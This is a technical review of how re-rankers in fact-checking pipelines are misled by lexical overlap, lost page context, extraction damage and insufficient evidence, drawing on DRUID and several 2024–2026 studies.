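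Distractors also occur outside fact-checking. For the question of who won the Academy Award for best original score (−4.92), the gold passage from Wikipedia is a table of years, films and nominees. The passage with the highest BM25 score is a paragraph on how the category's name changed over the decades. It repeatedly mentions the Academy, awards and scores but doesn't answer the question.

### The claims below −0.5

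Hagström and colleagues divided the DRUID claims at a separation score of −0.5. A fifth of the claims fall below it.

| Re-ranker | P@1, claims below −0.5 (20%) | P@1, all other claims (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Cohere | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Jina turbo | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Jina base | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| BGE | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.82 |

BM25 scores zero in the left-hand column by construction, because the column includes only claims for which some non-gold passage has a higher BM25 score than every gold passage. It therefore means little that the re-rankers beat BM25 there, since a single right answer would be enough.

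A random pick is a better comparison. Across all 875 claims, with about two gold passages out of four, it would be right roughly half the time. Below −0.5 it would probably do a little worse, because a distractor is more likely to rank first when a claim has few gold passages. Suppose, for example, that a third of the claims have one gold passage out of four, a third have two and a third have three, and that BM25 orders the passages at random. Among the claims where a non-gold passage ranks first, a random pick would then be right 42% of the time. All six re-rankers scored lower than that.

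Picking a passage at random would be right at least 20% of the time, because no claim has more than five passages and each claim has at least one gold passage. Cohere scored 10%, Jina turbo 13% and Jina base 18%, although with about 175 claims, Jina base's score is too close to 20% to be strong evidence that it did worse than chance. BGE and the GPT models scored above 20%, so whether they did worse than chance depends on how many gold passages these claims have, which the paper doesn't report.

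A re-ranker that could not distinguish gold passages from the others would score at chance. A score well below chance means that something steers the re-ranker away from the gold passages. For every claim in this group, a non-gold passage shares more words with the claim than the gold passage does, so the cause must be the shared words or something correlated with them.

The split also shows that the re-rankers' small lead on DRUID comes mainly from the 20% of claims below −0.5. On the other 80%, no re-ranker beat BM25, a formula that runs on a laptop in milliseconds, by more than two points, and Jina base did six points worse. GPT-4o tied with BM25 on that 80%, so its whole lead comes from getting a third of the remaining claims right.

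The table these figures come from gives the threshold as 0.5, but another table in the paper gives −0.5. BM25's scores show that −0.5 is correct. If the threshold were +0.5, a gold passage would lead for every claim above it and BM25 would get them all right, but it gets only 83% right. The final version, *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the FEVER workshop in Vienna in July 2025. All its scores match the preprint's, and the minus sign is still missing.

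### Does the web have more distractors?

Hagström and colleagues suggest that DRUID is harder for re-rankers because it has more distractors than the other datasets. Their figures for BGE don't show this directly.

| Dataset | Share of queries below −0.5 | BGE's P@1 below −0.5 | BGE's P@1 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32% | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| LitQA2 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| DRUID | 20% | 0.24 | 0.85 |

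DRUID has the smallest share of queries below −0.5, possibly only because it has so few passages per claim. A list of four passages is less likely to contain a distractor than a list of 16 or 145. Nobody has counted the distractors in the three datasets. The paper states that they are common among the low-scoring queries after inspecting some samples, a few of which it prints.

DRUID does stand out when the re-ranker is compared with chance. On Natural Questions, with one gold passage among 16 on average, BGE's 0.31 is far better than a random pick, and on LitQA2, with one among 145, its 0.47 beats chance by an even larger margin. So when the wording favours the wrong passage in a Wikipedia page or a scientific article, BGE still has a fair chance of finding the right one. On DRUID's web evidence, it does no better than a random pick, and perhaps worse.

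The study has another measure of how closely the re-rankers follow BM25:

$$\Delta P@1=P@1-P@1_{\text{BM25}}$$

The second term is a re-ranker's P@1 when BM25's scores, rather than the annotators' labels, determine which passages count as relevant. For every re-ranker, the difference is positive on Natural Questions (0.08 to 0.40) and negative on DRUID (−0.10 to −0.21). Hagström and colleagues conclude that re-rankers agree with BM25 more than with the gold labels on DRUID.

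This measure is hard to trust for DRUID, and the split at −0.5 is stronger evidence. Below −0.5, BM25's top-ranked passage is never gold, so a re-ranker's two shares could not add up to more than 1 if that passage were the only one counted as relevant under BM25. They add up to 1.04 for both BGE and GPT-4o and to 1.09 for GPT-4o mini. More than one passage therefore seems to count for some claims, and with only four to choose from, a re-ranker could then match BM25 quite often by chance.

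### Possible causes

Hagström and colleagues didn't test why the re-rankers favour passages that share words with the claim. One plausible cause is that a re-ranker trained on search questions learns to treat shared words as a sign of relevance. This usually works for questions, because web pages rarely repeat a question without answering it. It is less reliable for claims, because anyone who shares, mocks or debunks a claim is likely to repeat its words.

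Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the page titles from *DuReader_retrieval*, a Chinese benchmark of more than 90,000 queries from the search engine Baidu, because the titles overlapped so much with the queries that a system could have scored well just by matching the two. They also trained a re-ranker with wrong passages sampled from BM25's results, which should teach a model not to rely on shared words alone. But those are passages that fail to answer a question, so a model may learn little from them about passages that restate a claim.

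The instructions may be another cause. The RankGPT prompt tells the model to rank passages by relevance to the query, which in this test was just the claim, whereas the gold labels are based on whether a passage provides sufficient evidence. A list of politicians' statements that includes the claim is relevant in the ordinary sense, even if it doesn't provide that evidence. GPT-4o did better when its query asked whether the claim was accurate, which suggests that some of its errors came from ranking by a different criterion from the one it was graded on.

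Some of the effect attributed to shared words may also come from missing context. A careful reader who saw only the sentence "There is no record of Washington ever making this statement" couldn't be sure that it settles the claim, because it doesn't identify the statement. The Wisconsin figures are "statewide" in a passage that never names the state. Passages like these have low BM25 scores because they were cut from their documents, and a re-ranker that understood meaning perfectly might still rank them low. The separation score doesn't distinguish such a re-ranker from one that merely counts words.

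### What four passages can and can't test

DRUID wasn't designed as a ranking test, which Hagström and colleagues list among their study's limitations. The most important consequence is that a re-ranker had already chosen its pages and extracts. That re-ranker, rerank-english-v3.0, is also the Cohere entry in the 2025 test.

This puts Cohere at a disadvantage because the non-gold passages it has to rank are mostly ones it had already mistakenly scored highly. Its two-point lead over BM25 is weak evidence of how it would do on a fresh set of pages. If the other re-rankers tend to make the same mistakes as Cohere, the selection hurts them as well. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that this selection probably makes the passages more adversarial.

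BM25, by contrast, had no part in the selection but benefits from it, because it never had to rank the cookie notices, menus and stray paragraphs that fill the pages of a real search. The DRUID scores therefore show that a second re-ranker adds little once the first has reduced forty pages to four passages, not that BM25 could replace the first re-ranker in a fact-checking system.

The filter that removed near-copies of the claim from DRUID has the opposite effect. A live system without such a filter would face more blatant distractors than this test contains.

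Testing re-rankers on only four on-topic passages also misses errors that appear in long lists. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) gave re-rankers more and more documents to score. The gains shrank as the number grew, and beyond a certain point the results got worse. The re-rankers often gave high scores to documents that shared neither words nor meaning with the query, so following shared words is not their only error. DRUID can hardly reveal this kind of error, since fewer than 2% of its passages are irrelevant.

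### Evidence from 2026

The GPT models in the 2025 study date from July and August 2024. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) tested the more recent GPT-5-mini and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They concluded that language models don't rank like BM25 with a better vocabulary.

Arat and Sefer used 345 groups of eight news articles. Professional editors had assembled and summarised each group. The first sentence of the summary served as the query, and each model received shortened versions of all eight articles in shuffled order and ranked them by relevance. Arat and Sefer compared the rankings with BM25's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0, on average, for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.41 means that about 70% of article pairs are in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance.

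| Model | Kendall's tau with BM25 | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | about 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | about 70% |

The models' top three articles also contained fewer of the query's words than BM25's top three did, by five to nine percentage points.

This rules out the idea that a language model only reproduces BM25's ranking using more compute. It doesn't contradict the DRUID result, because editors had chosen all eight articles in each group as sources on the same story. The tau values therefore describe how a model orders articles that are all suitable. They don't show whether it would rank a passage that repeats the query above one that settles it. The GPT models departed from BM25 in DRUID too, finding a gold passage for about a third of the claims on which BM25 always fails, but the two thirds they missed are the ones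 that matter for fact-checking.

The tau values also don't suggest that more capable models rely less on word overlap, since GPT-5-mini's rankings agreed most with BM25's and Llama 3.1 8B's agreed least.

Arat and Sefer also compared a small cross-encoder with GPT-5.4-mini on 123 search queries, each with 100 passages graded by human judges. On average, 69% of the cross-encoder's top three passages were relevant, compared with 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's, but the two top-three lists typically shared only about one passage. Two re-rankers with similar scores can therefore give a fact-checker quite different evidence.

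Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, tested a newer configuration of an older model, the cross-encoder BGE-reranker-v2-m3, on seven search datasets. It belongs to the same family as the BGE model in the 2025 study. For each query, it re-ranked the top 30 results from an embedding search. The scores are nDCG@10.

| Dataset | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | find research on the pandemic | 0.666 | 0.808 |
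| FiQA | answer questions about finance | 0.385 | 0.426 |
| SciFact | find abstracts that bear on a scientific claim | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| NFCorpus | find medical research on nutrition | 0.337 | 0.340 |
| Quora | find duplicate questions | 0.891 | 0.893 |
| SciDocs | find related scientific papers | 0.197 | 0.190 |
| ArguAna | find the counterargument to an argument | 0.595 | 0.479 |

SciFact is the closest of these to fact-checking, and re-ranking added only two points there, even though scientific abstracts are clean text. ArguAna is the most interesting for a system that has to find refutations, because its queries are arguments and the right result is the text that argues against them. Re-ranking lowered the score by almost 12 points there. Chauhan and Agarwal attribute this to a known weakness of re-rankers built to judge relevance. An argument for the same side may well look more relevant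 than one against it, much as a page that repeats a false claim can look more relevant than one that refutes it. But Chauhan and Agarwal didn't examine which passages the re-ranker moved up, so this explanation is a guess.

Neither study includes labelled distractors. Hagström and colleagues called for a purpose-built dataset, possibly with some artificial examples, in which similar but useless passages compete with gold ones. Without results on such a test, the scores of 0.32 and 0.34 for the two 2024 GPT models can't be assumed to apply to the language models of 2026, which may resist distractors much better.

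## Missing titles, lost context and badly extracted text

A re-ranker scores only the text it receives. A person who opens a web page also sees its title, date, headings and earlier paragraphs, which often supply a name, year or place that a later sentence leaves out. This information is the passage's document context, and most of it is lost when a system splits the page into passages. For example, the passage "There is no record of Washington ever making this statement" no longer includes the statement it refers to. Other damage happens earlier, when software extracts the text from the page's code.

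### What a passage loses when it leaves its page

Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2023), in *DAPR*, measured how often failed searches involve passages that have lost their context. They ran BM25 and three neural search models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, searching Wikipedia passages. For 895 questions, none of the four systems put a gold passage in its first ten results. They then read the gold passages for those 895 questions and found that for 479 of them (53.5%, or about 13% of all the questions), no gold passage was enough to answer the question without the rest of its page.

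They sorted the gaps into four kinds. The shares below are out of 1,031 pairs of question and gold passage, and a pair can have more than one label.

| What the passage lacks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What a word refers to | 22.1% | a paragraph about "the song" that doesn't name it |
| The page's main topic | 21.3% | a report of Mario Cuomo's keynote speech that doesn't say it was at the 1984 Democratic convention |
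| A linking fact from elsewhere on the page | 10.0% | "Roman was once married to" a basketball player, when the question is about "Tammy from Basketball Wives" |
| The meaning of an acronym | 1.2% | "BBBP" for the Indian campaign Beti Bachao, Beti Padhao |

Some of the 895 failures count as failures only because the annotations are incomplete. For the question about the 1984 convention, one neural model ranked a passage from another page first. That passage also named Cuomo, but the Natural Questions annotators had never marked it.

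Hagström and colleagues found the same gaps among the questions with low separation scores. One question asks for the cast of the Indian television series *Tumhi Ho Bandhu Sakha Tumhi*. The gold passage lists actors and characters but never names the series, while the distractor names it and explains that it ended because of low ratings. The separation score is −3.68, and including the gold passage's page title would have made up much of the difference.

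### One sentence, with and without its title

Suppose a 100-word paragraph from the Norvale council's website contains the sentence "From 1 March only electric buses may run on public routes." The sentence alone can't show whether Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021, because it could describe any town in any year. Adding the page's title, "Norvale Town Council: minutes of 12 January 2021, diesel buses", before the sentence supplies the town and year needed to confirm the claim.

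The title also raises the BM25 score. With the word weights used earlier, the paragraph alone scores 0.92, all from "buses". The ten-word title adds "Norvale", "diesel", "2021" and a second "buses", which raises the score to 4.95. The forum post that merely repeats the rumour still scores higher, at 8.07. For a cross-encoder, the title does more than add matching words, because it supplies the town and year needed to connect the sentence with the claim.

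Adding a title can't restore all the lost context. If the sentence appeared under the heading "Motions defeated", it would be evidence against the claim, and only the heading would show that.

### Putting the title in front

This repair takes no extra model. The system copies the page title to the start of every passage from that page, then searches or re-ranks as usual. Wang and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

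- They combined the neural score of each passage with a BM25 score for its whole page, so that a passage from a promising page moves up.
- They used software to pick ten key phrases from each page and put those in front instead of the title.
- They used a language model to find what words like "the venue" refer to and added the answer in brackets, as in "the venue (The Half Moon)".

The combined score is a weighted average:

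$$s(q,p,d)=\alpha\,\hat{s}_{\text{BM25}}(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat{s}_{\text{neural}}(q,p)$$

Here *q* is the query, *p* the passage and *d* its page. Hats mark scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the top candidates, and *α* sets the weight of the page.

The table shows the range of nDCG@10 scores, out of 100, across the three neural models. The "hard questions" are the 479 from the error analysis. Genomics is a collection of biomedical papers.

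| Method | Hard questions | All of Natural Questions | Genomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 0 | 46.6–47.7 | 37.2–43.5 |
| Page score added | 0.8–3.5 | 48.2–49.0 | 40.8–44.7 |
| Title in front | 33.6–39.8 | 53.6–54.2 | 25.8–31.6 |
| Key phrases in front | 11.8–16.7 | 48.7–49.2 | 34.3–41.0 |
| References explained | 11.8–13.0 | 48.2–49.5 | 37.3–42.5 |

The first row has zeros because Wang and colleagues chose the hard questions for their zero scores, so any change could only raise the result. Titles raised it by more than 30 points, but the page score barely raised it. The page score gives every passage on a page the same bonus, so it helped the system find the right page, which it had often found anyway, but did little to pick out the right paragraph.

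Titles lowered one model's score on Genomics by 11.9 points. Scientific titles there average 22 tokens, compared with about five on Wikipedia, and Wang and colleagues found that these long titles add many terms that appear in neither the query nor the passage. Some pages also lack a usable title. In one MS MARCO collection, drawn from the Bing search engine's index, 10.1% of documents have a title that is empty or contains only punctuation marks.

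### The 2025 trial of titles and generated context

Wang and colleagues tested first-stage search. Hagström and colleagues tried titles on re-rankers, along with a second repair called contextual retrieval, which Anthropic had described in 2024. In that method, a language model, here GPT-4o mini, writes some context for each passage, which the system adds to the passage before ranking. For the Norvale paragraph it might write "This is from the January 2021 minutes of Norvale Town Council and concerns the replacement of diesel buses." Unlike a title, this context can differ from passage to passage and can include the relevant heading or date.

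The scores are P@1.

| Re-ranker | Natural Questions: plain | With title | With generated context | DRUID: plain | With title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
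| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

On Natural Questions, adding titles raised Cohere's score from 0.65 to 0.77 and helped the two Jina models about as much. All the candidates for a question come from one Wikipedia page and have the same title, so the gain must come from making individual passages easier to connect with the question, not from identifying the right page. Titles didn't help GPT-4o, which received all the passages of a page in one prompt, in their original order, and so may already have had the context that the title supplies.

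Adding titles on DRUID raised Cohere's score only from 0.68 to 0.71, and no re-ranker gained more than four points. BM25 gained two, so the neural models' narrow lead hardly changed. Hagström and colleagues attribute the small gains to missing or inaccurate titles. The way they built the dataset may also have contributed. The Cohere model chose DRUID's extracts by scoring pieces of each page, apparently without the title, so a piece that makes sense only with its title would probably have been left out. If so, DRUID understates how much good titles could help in a live search.

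Generated context did worse than titles on Natural Questions for every re-ranker, and it lowered the scores of BM25 and both GPT models. On LitQA2, the set of questions about biology papers, it lowered every score. Cohere fell from 0.76 to 0.69 and BM25 from 0.67 to 0.58, while titles had raised both by three points. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that the model described the same paper over and over, which would make 145 paragraphs of one article look more alike.

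Hagström and colleagues lacked the computing capacity to run the method on DRUID, so it is unknown whether generated context helps on web evidence, where titles are worst and a substitute would be most useful. The method's computing demands also matter for live fact-checking. A model has to read enough of a page to work out where each passage fits, and the system of Sriram and colleagues, for example, produced about 500 passages per question.

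### Rewriting evidence so that it stands alone

A model can also rewrite a passage instead of adding text to it. *From Articles to Premises* does this for the evidence in PolitiFact's articles. PolitiFact's journalists link to their sources, so the team treated each sentence with such a link as evidence. From 13,106 articles, they collected 49,718 links that also appeared in the article's source list, and they removed sentences that state the verdict.

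They then gave a language model the whole article, the claim and the position of one linked sentence, and told it to rewrite the sentence so that it made sense on its own and kept its meaning. "He took office in 2019" might become "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". In another version, the model extracted stand-alone statements from anywhere in the article, at most as many as there were linked sentences.

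The team tested six language models as rewriters. For each version, they put the evidence from all the articles into one BM25 index and searched it with each claim. MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average over claims of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the first gold item. A claim scores zero if there is no gold item in the top ten. In a separate test, models judged each claim true or false using the evidence from its own article. F1 in that test is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, and a perfect score is 1.

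| Evidence | MRR@10 | Recall at 10 | F1, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked sentences, unchanged | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Linked sentences, rewritten | 0.46–0.59 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.61–0.74 |
| Statements from the whole article | 0.78–0.88 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.72–0.81 |

The best rewriter, Llama 3.3 70B, raised MRR@10 by 37%, although the paper's abstract puts the largest gain at 30%.

The search test is biased towards the rewritten versions because the rewriting model saw the claim that later served as the query. The model rewrote each claim's gold sentences with that claim in view, but rewrote the rest of the index while looking at other claims. Any word it borrowed from the claim therefore made the gold sentence easier for BM25 to find, whether or not the sentence became clearer. The team notes that this overlap may explain part of the advantage of the statements taken from whole articles.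 The gains in the true-or-false test are better evidence that the rewriting made the sentences more useful, because that test involves no search.

Rewriting can also change the facts. To check for this, the team used a model to estimate the probability that each rewritten sentence implied its original. Qwen3-14B, whose rewriting helped the search least, averaged 0.91, mostly because it changed very little. Llama 3.3 70B, whose rewriting helped most, averaged 0.67, so the more useful edits were also harder to confirm automatically. Two annotators with a background in fact-checking read 200 statements written by another model, Qwen3-235B, and found no factual inconsistencies.

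PolitiFact's sentences were also a favourable starting point because a journalist had already selected them and written them clearly. On the open web, a rewriter that sees the claim could add the claim's words to an unrelated passage, turning it into a distractor. The PrimeFacts experiment can't show how often that would happen.

### The right subject in the wrong year

Context can also go unused even when it is available. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, studied a question-answering system for the Wyoming Department of Transportation. Its 1,128 documents include manuals and reports that the department reissues over the years, so many passages are near-copies with different dates. An embedding search found 30 candidates, and a BGE cross-encoder re-ranked them and kept ten.

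Re-ranking lowered the share of answers that the retrieved passages fully supported. The drop was 0.065 in the plain system and 0.051 in a system that first sent each question to a single category of documents. Subedi and colleagues explain that the embedding search already favoured the right section, year and version, and that the cross-encoder promoted passages on the right topic from the wrong year or version.

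On five other collections, the same re-ranking step raised the plain system's share of supported answers by 0.021 to 0.080. This suggests that near-identical editions were the problem, but the evidence is weak. The Wyoming test has only 200 questions, so the larger fall amounts to at most 13 answers, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. A small language model judged whether the passages supported each answer, and in a related check it agreed only weakly with a human rater. The paper also doesn't report how many wrong-year passages moved up.

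The danger is still real for fact-checking because governments publish unemployment and crime tables every month in nearly the same words, and checking a claim about May 2021 requires that month's table.

### How extraction damages text

A fact-checking system receives web pages as HTML, and an extraction tool has to find the main text and remove the boilerplate. *ReScraper* (2026) lists these types of boilerplate: menus, headers and footers, sidebars, advertisements, cookie notices, share buttons, login boxes, links to related pages and comment forms.

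Most tools for extracting text from web pages rely on simple clues. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes how jusText splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its share of linked text and its share of very common words such as "the". Running prose has more of these words and fewer links than a menu. Boilerpipe feeds similar clues into decision trees learned from examples. Trafilatura uses hand-written rules, falls back on other tools when those fail, and tries to keep lists, tables and comments as well as sentences. *PACE* (2026) points out that such methods assume a page looks like an ordinary article, so they may struggle with a publisher's unusual template, interactive pages and tables.

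Boilerplate left in extracted text can distort a page's BM25 score. If 60 words of menu remain attached to the 100-word extract from the Norvale minutes, its score falls from 3.47 to 2.73, because the formula penalizes length. A list of related links can raise a score by adding words from the claim. For example, a page about a swimming pool contains every word of the claim if its sidebar includes the link "Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021: readers react".

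Text extraction can flatten a table into a single line. A table of Norvale's buses might come out as "Year Diesel Electric 2020 31 4 2021 0 38". A careful reader can still work out that the town had no diesel buses in 2021. If the system then cuts the text after "31 4", the next passage begins "2021 0 38", and without the column headings a reader can't tell what the numbers count.

**Scripts and paywalls.** Some pages load their text with JavaScript, so a tool that only downloads the HTML gets the page without its text. A paywalled page may yield only the headline, a few opening lines and a prompt to subscribe. *ReScraper* counts an extraction as failed if it contains only a teaser.

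DRUID's passages combine up to three pieces of a page. If one piece ends with the council approving a plan for electric buses, and the next begins "It takes effect in March", "it" could refer to a parking charge mentioned much further down the page. The marker "[...]" shows that text is missing but not what it said.

### Measuring the extraction tools

For *WCXB*, Foley (2026) collected 2,008 pages of seven types from 1,613 websites between September 2025 and March 2026, and tested 13 extraction tools on the 1,497 pages in the development set. Each tool's F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of extracted words that belong to the correct text and recall *R* is the share of the correct text's words that the tool extracted. The table covers six of the tools.

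| Type of page | Best of the six | Trafilatura | Worst of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Documentation | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Service page | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Forum | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Grid of products | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| List of items with summaries | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Single product | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Almost all of these tools extract text well from news reports and published fact-checks. But several discard forum discussions because they treat anything labelled as a comment as boilerplate, so a fact-checker using them would miss the origin of a rumour that started on a forum.

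Foley wrote rs-trafilatura, the tool with the highest overall score, and tuned it on the development set. Foley also ran seven of the tools on the other 511 pages, which were held out from tuning, and rs-trafilatura still led with 0.90 against 0.84 for Trafilatura. A language model drafted the correct texts and only one person checked them, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed.

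Foley also listed short phrases that a good extraction must include and others, taken from boilerplate, that it must leave out. Resiliparse found 74.5% of the required phrases and let through 22.8% of the unwanted ones. Goose3 let through only 2.4% but missed half of the required phrases. For a system with a re-ranker, extra boilerplate is probably less harmful than missing text, because the re-ranker can rank a stray menu low but can't recover a missing paragraph.

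In 23 of the 2,008 pages, the text appears only after scripts run. A tool got full marks on these pages if it returned nothing, which is correct but leaves a fact-checker without the page's text.

F1 ignores word order, so a flattened table scores as well as an intact one if every number is kept. The scores therefore don't reflect one of the kinds of damage that matter most for claims about statistics. Foley also didn't test ranking, so the figures show how much text the tools lose but not how many gold passages rank lower as a result.

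### Typos and corrupted text

The gold passage on unemployment in Wisconsin contains the run-together word "datashows" and the incomplete date "May 22, 202". Hagström and colleagues don't explain these errors. The first could come from a tool that removed a link's code and the space after it, and the second may be the original writer's typo. BM25 treats "datashows" as one unknown word, which does no harm here because the claim contains neither "data" nor "shows". The broken date matters more to a reader, who needs the year to tell whether the figure is from the period the claim calls "now".

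A typo in a rare word can sharply lower a passage's BM25 score. If the Norvale minutes spelled the town "Norvle", their score would fall from 3.47 to 1.56, because the rarest word carries the most weight. A neural re-ranker splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so it may still match the name, but experiments are needed to show how often it does. The DRUID team, Hagström and colleagues, cite earlier studies in which typos and corrupted text disrupted systems that answer from retrieved passages. They didn't count such errors in their own passages, and the 2025 re-ranker test didn't vary them.

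Differences between DRUID and DRUID+ suggest that re-rankers may avoid the worst text. Average reading ease is almost the same in both, but its standard deviation is 24.7 in DRUID+ and 16.6 in DRUID. Badly extracted text would produce extreme scores. A 200-word menu without a full stop counts as a single sentence, and at one and a half syllables per word it would score about −123, while ordinary prose scores between 0 and 100. The spread of perplexity is also nearly three times as wide in DRUID+. The Cohere re-ranker, which chose the pages for DRUID, probably passed over many of the strangest ones, although the two versions also differ in ways unrelated to the re-ranker.

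## On-topic passages that do not settle the claim

A passage may not settle a claim even when its title, date and wording reach the re-ranker intact. About half of the passages in DRUID do not settle their claims.

One passage found for the DRUID claim "Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala" describes Guatemala's request to join a court case between Belize and Honduras over the islands. It mentions that Guatemala also claims them and that Belize wants the court to declare them Belizean. The passage contains six of the claim's seven words, but a pending court case doesn't establish who owns the islands, and the passage is labelled "insufficient, neutral". Llama 3.1 8B, one of the language models that Hagström and colleagues tested, gave the claim a 0.20 probability of being true without the passage. With it, the probability rose to 0.39, almost level with the 0.41 for the correct answer,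 "not enough information".

### Four ways to fall short

DRUID's four labels for insufficient evidence describe different gaps. The table below applies them to invented passages about the claim "Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021". The BM25 scores use the word weights from the earlier example and assume that each sentence is in a 100-word passage with no other words from the claim.

| Sentence in the passage | Label under DRUID's rules | BM25 score |
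|---|---|---|
| The mayor says Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021, and the bus company says it did not. | insufficient, contradictory | 5.96 |
| In 2021 a Norvale committee recommended replacing all diesel buses. | insufficient, leaning towards support | 4.76 |
| Norvale spent much of 2021 debating the future of its diesel buses. | insufficient, neutral | 4.76 |
| A passenger photographed two diesel buses in Norvale in 2022. | insufficient, leaning towards refutation | 4.12 |
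| From 1 March 2021 only electric buses may run on public routes in Norvale. | supports | 3.47 |

The only passage that settles the claim comes last. A neural re-ranker doesn't depend on exact words, but one that scores topical fit has the same difficulty, because all five passages are about the right buses in the right town. The committee's recommendation and the council's rule differ by a single verb. Even a perfect judge of relevance, as DRUID defines relevance, would give nearly all of DRUID's passages the same score and so could hardly rank them.

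Ranking passages as evidence means asking whether the claim would have to be true, or false, if the passage were accurate. For question answering, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a text as sufficient if someone could use the information in it to give a plausible, definite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. By this definition, a diesel dealer's page that flatly denies the ban is sufficient, and whether to trust the dealer is a separate question.

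Useful text can be much rarer than it is in DRUID, where a re-ranker had already picked the passages. *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest on claims from Arabic tweets. The organisers collected 14,742 web pages for 200 claims and split them into 169,902 snippets of roughly one sentence each. An annotator judged the ten snippets that each entry ranked highest for each claim. Of the 3,720 labelled snippets, 95 (2.6%) were useful for checking the claim. In the better entry, about one snippet in 22 was useful.

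These figures reflect weak ranking as well as scarce evidence. Only one team entered. It submitted two runs, one of which ranked snippets by their similarity to the claim. Nobody labelled the other 166,000 or so snippets.

### When one passage is not enough

Some claims, like the earlier one about the founder of Acme, need several passages. *Sufficient Context* gives the example of asking which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding "This weekend, Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille" makes the text sufficient, although that sentence doesn't mention where Ali lives and would look like a poor match for the question.

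Sufficiency is a property of a set of passages. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (2024) calls a set an evidence group if its members together support the whole claim, and a minimal group if none of them is redundant. A claim can have several minimal groups.

Suppose the claim is "Norvale banned diesel buses in 2021 and doubled its bus fares a year later", and a re-ranker gives five passages these scores:

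| Passage | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | newspaper report on the diesel ban | 0.95 |
| B | the news agency's version of the same report | 0.94 |
| C | a copy of the report on a regional website | 0.93 |
| D | the council's press release on the ban | 0.91 |
| E | fare table: a single ticket cost 1.20 in 2021 and 2.40 in 2022 | 0.48 |

Each score is reasonable by itself, since A to D cover the more prominent half of the claim and E is only a fare table. But a system that keeps the top three passages keeps the same report three times and has nothing on fares. Each minimal group pairs E with one of A to D, so the system has found none of them. P@1 doesn't measure this failure. None of the passages confirms the whole claim, so none is gold in DRUID's terms and every ranking scores zero.

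Refuting the claim would be easier. If the fare table showed 1.20 in both years, E alone would prove the claim false.

One remedy is to choose passages in turn and reward each for what it adds. *Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (2026) has a model write several probes, each covering something the evidence has to show, and calculates the gain from adding passage *d* to the chosen set *S* as

$$\Delta(d\mid S)=\sum_{p}\max\bigl(0,\;g(p,d)-\gamma_S(p)\bigr)$$

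Here *g(p,d)* is how well passage *d* covers probe *p*, and *γ<sub>S</sub>(p)* is how well the chosen passages already cover it. For example, suppose there is one probe for the ban and one for the fares, A to D each cover the first at 0.9, and E covers the second at 0.8. Once the system has chosen A, passages B, C and D each add 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while E adds 0.8. The method combines this gain with the passage's ordinary relevance.

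*Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) points out that when passages are chosen one at a time, an early choice stays in the set even if later passages make it useless. The paper scores whole sets instead. Forty candidates form 91,390 sets of four, so a fast model first proposes promising sets and a slower one ranks them.

The system of Pavlíček and colleagues reselects its passages whenever a new search returns results, comparing them with the original claim each time. A newly found passage can therefore replace one that the argument needed.

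Variety alone doesn't solve the problem, because a passage can differ from the others without containing the missing fact. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, tested retrieval for report writing, where a good set of passages answers many sub-questions. They tried maximal marginal relevance, a standard method that favours relevant passages unlike those already chosen. It raised the share of sub-questions answered by one or two percentage points for BM25, but lowered it by four to nine for two neural search models. Re-ranking with a language model, RankFirst, did better, but its results still answered only 52% to 56% of the sub-questions.

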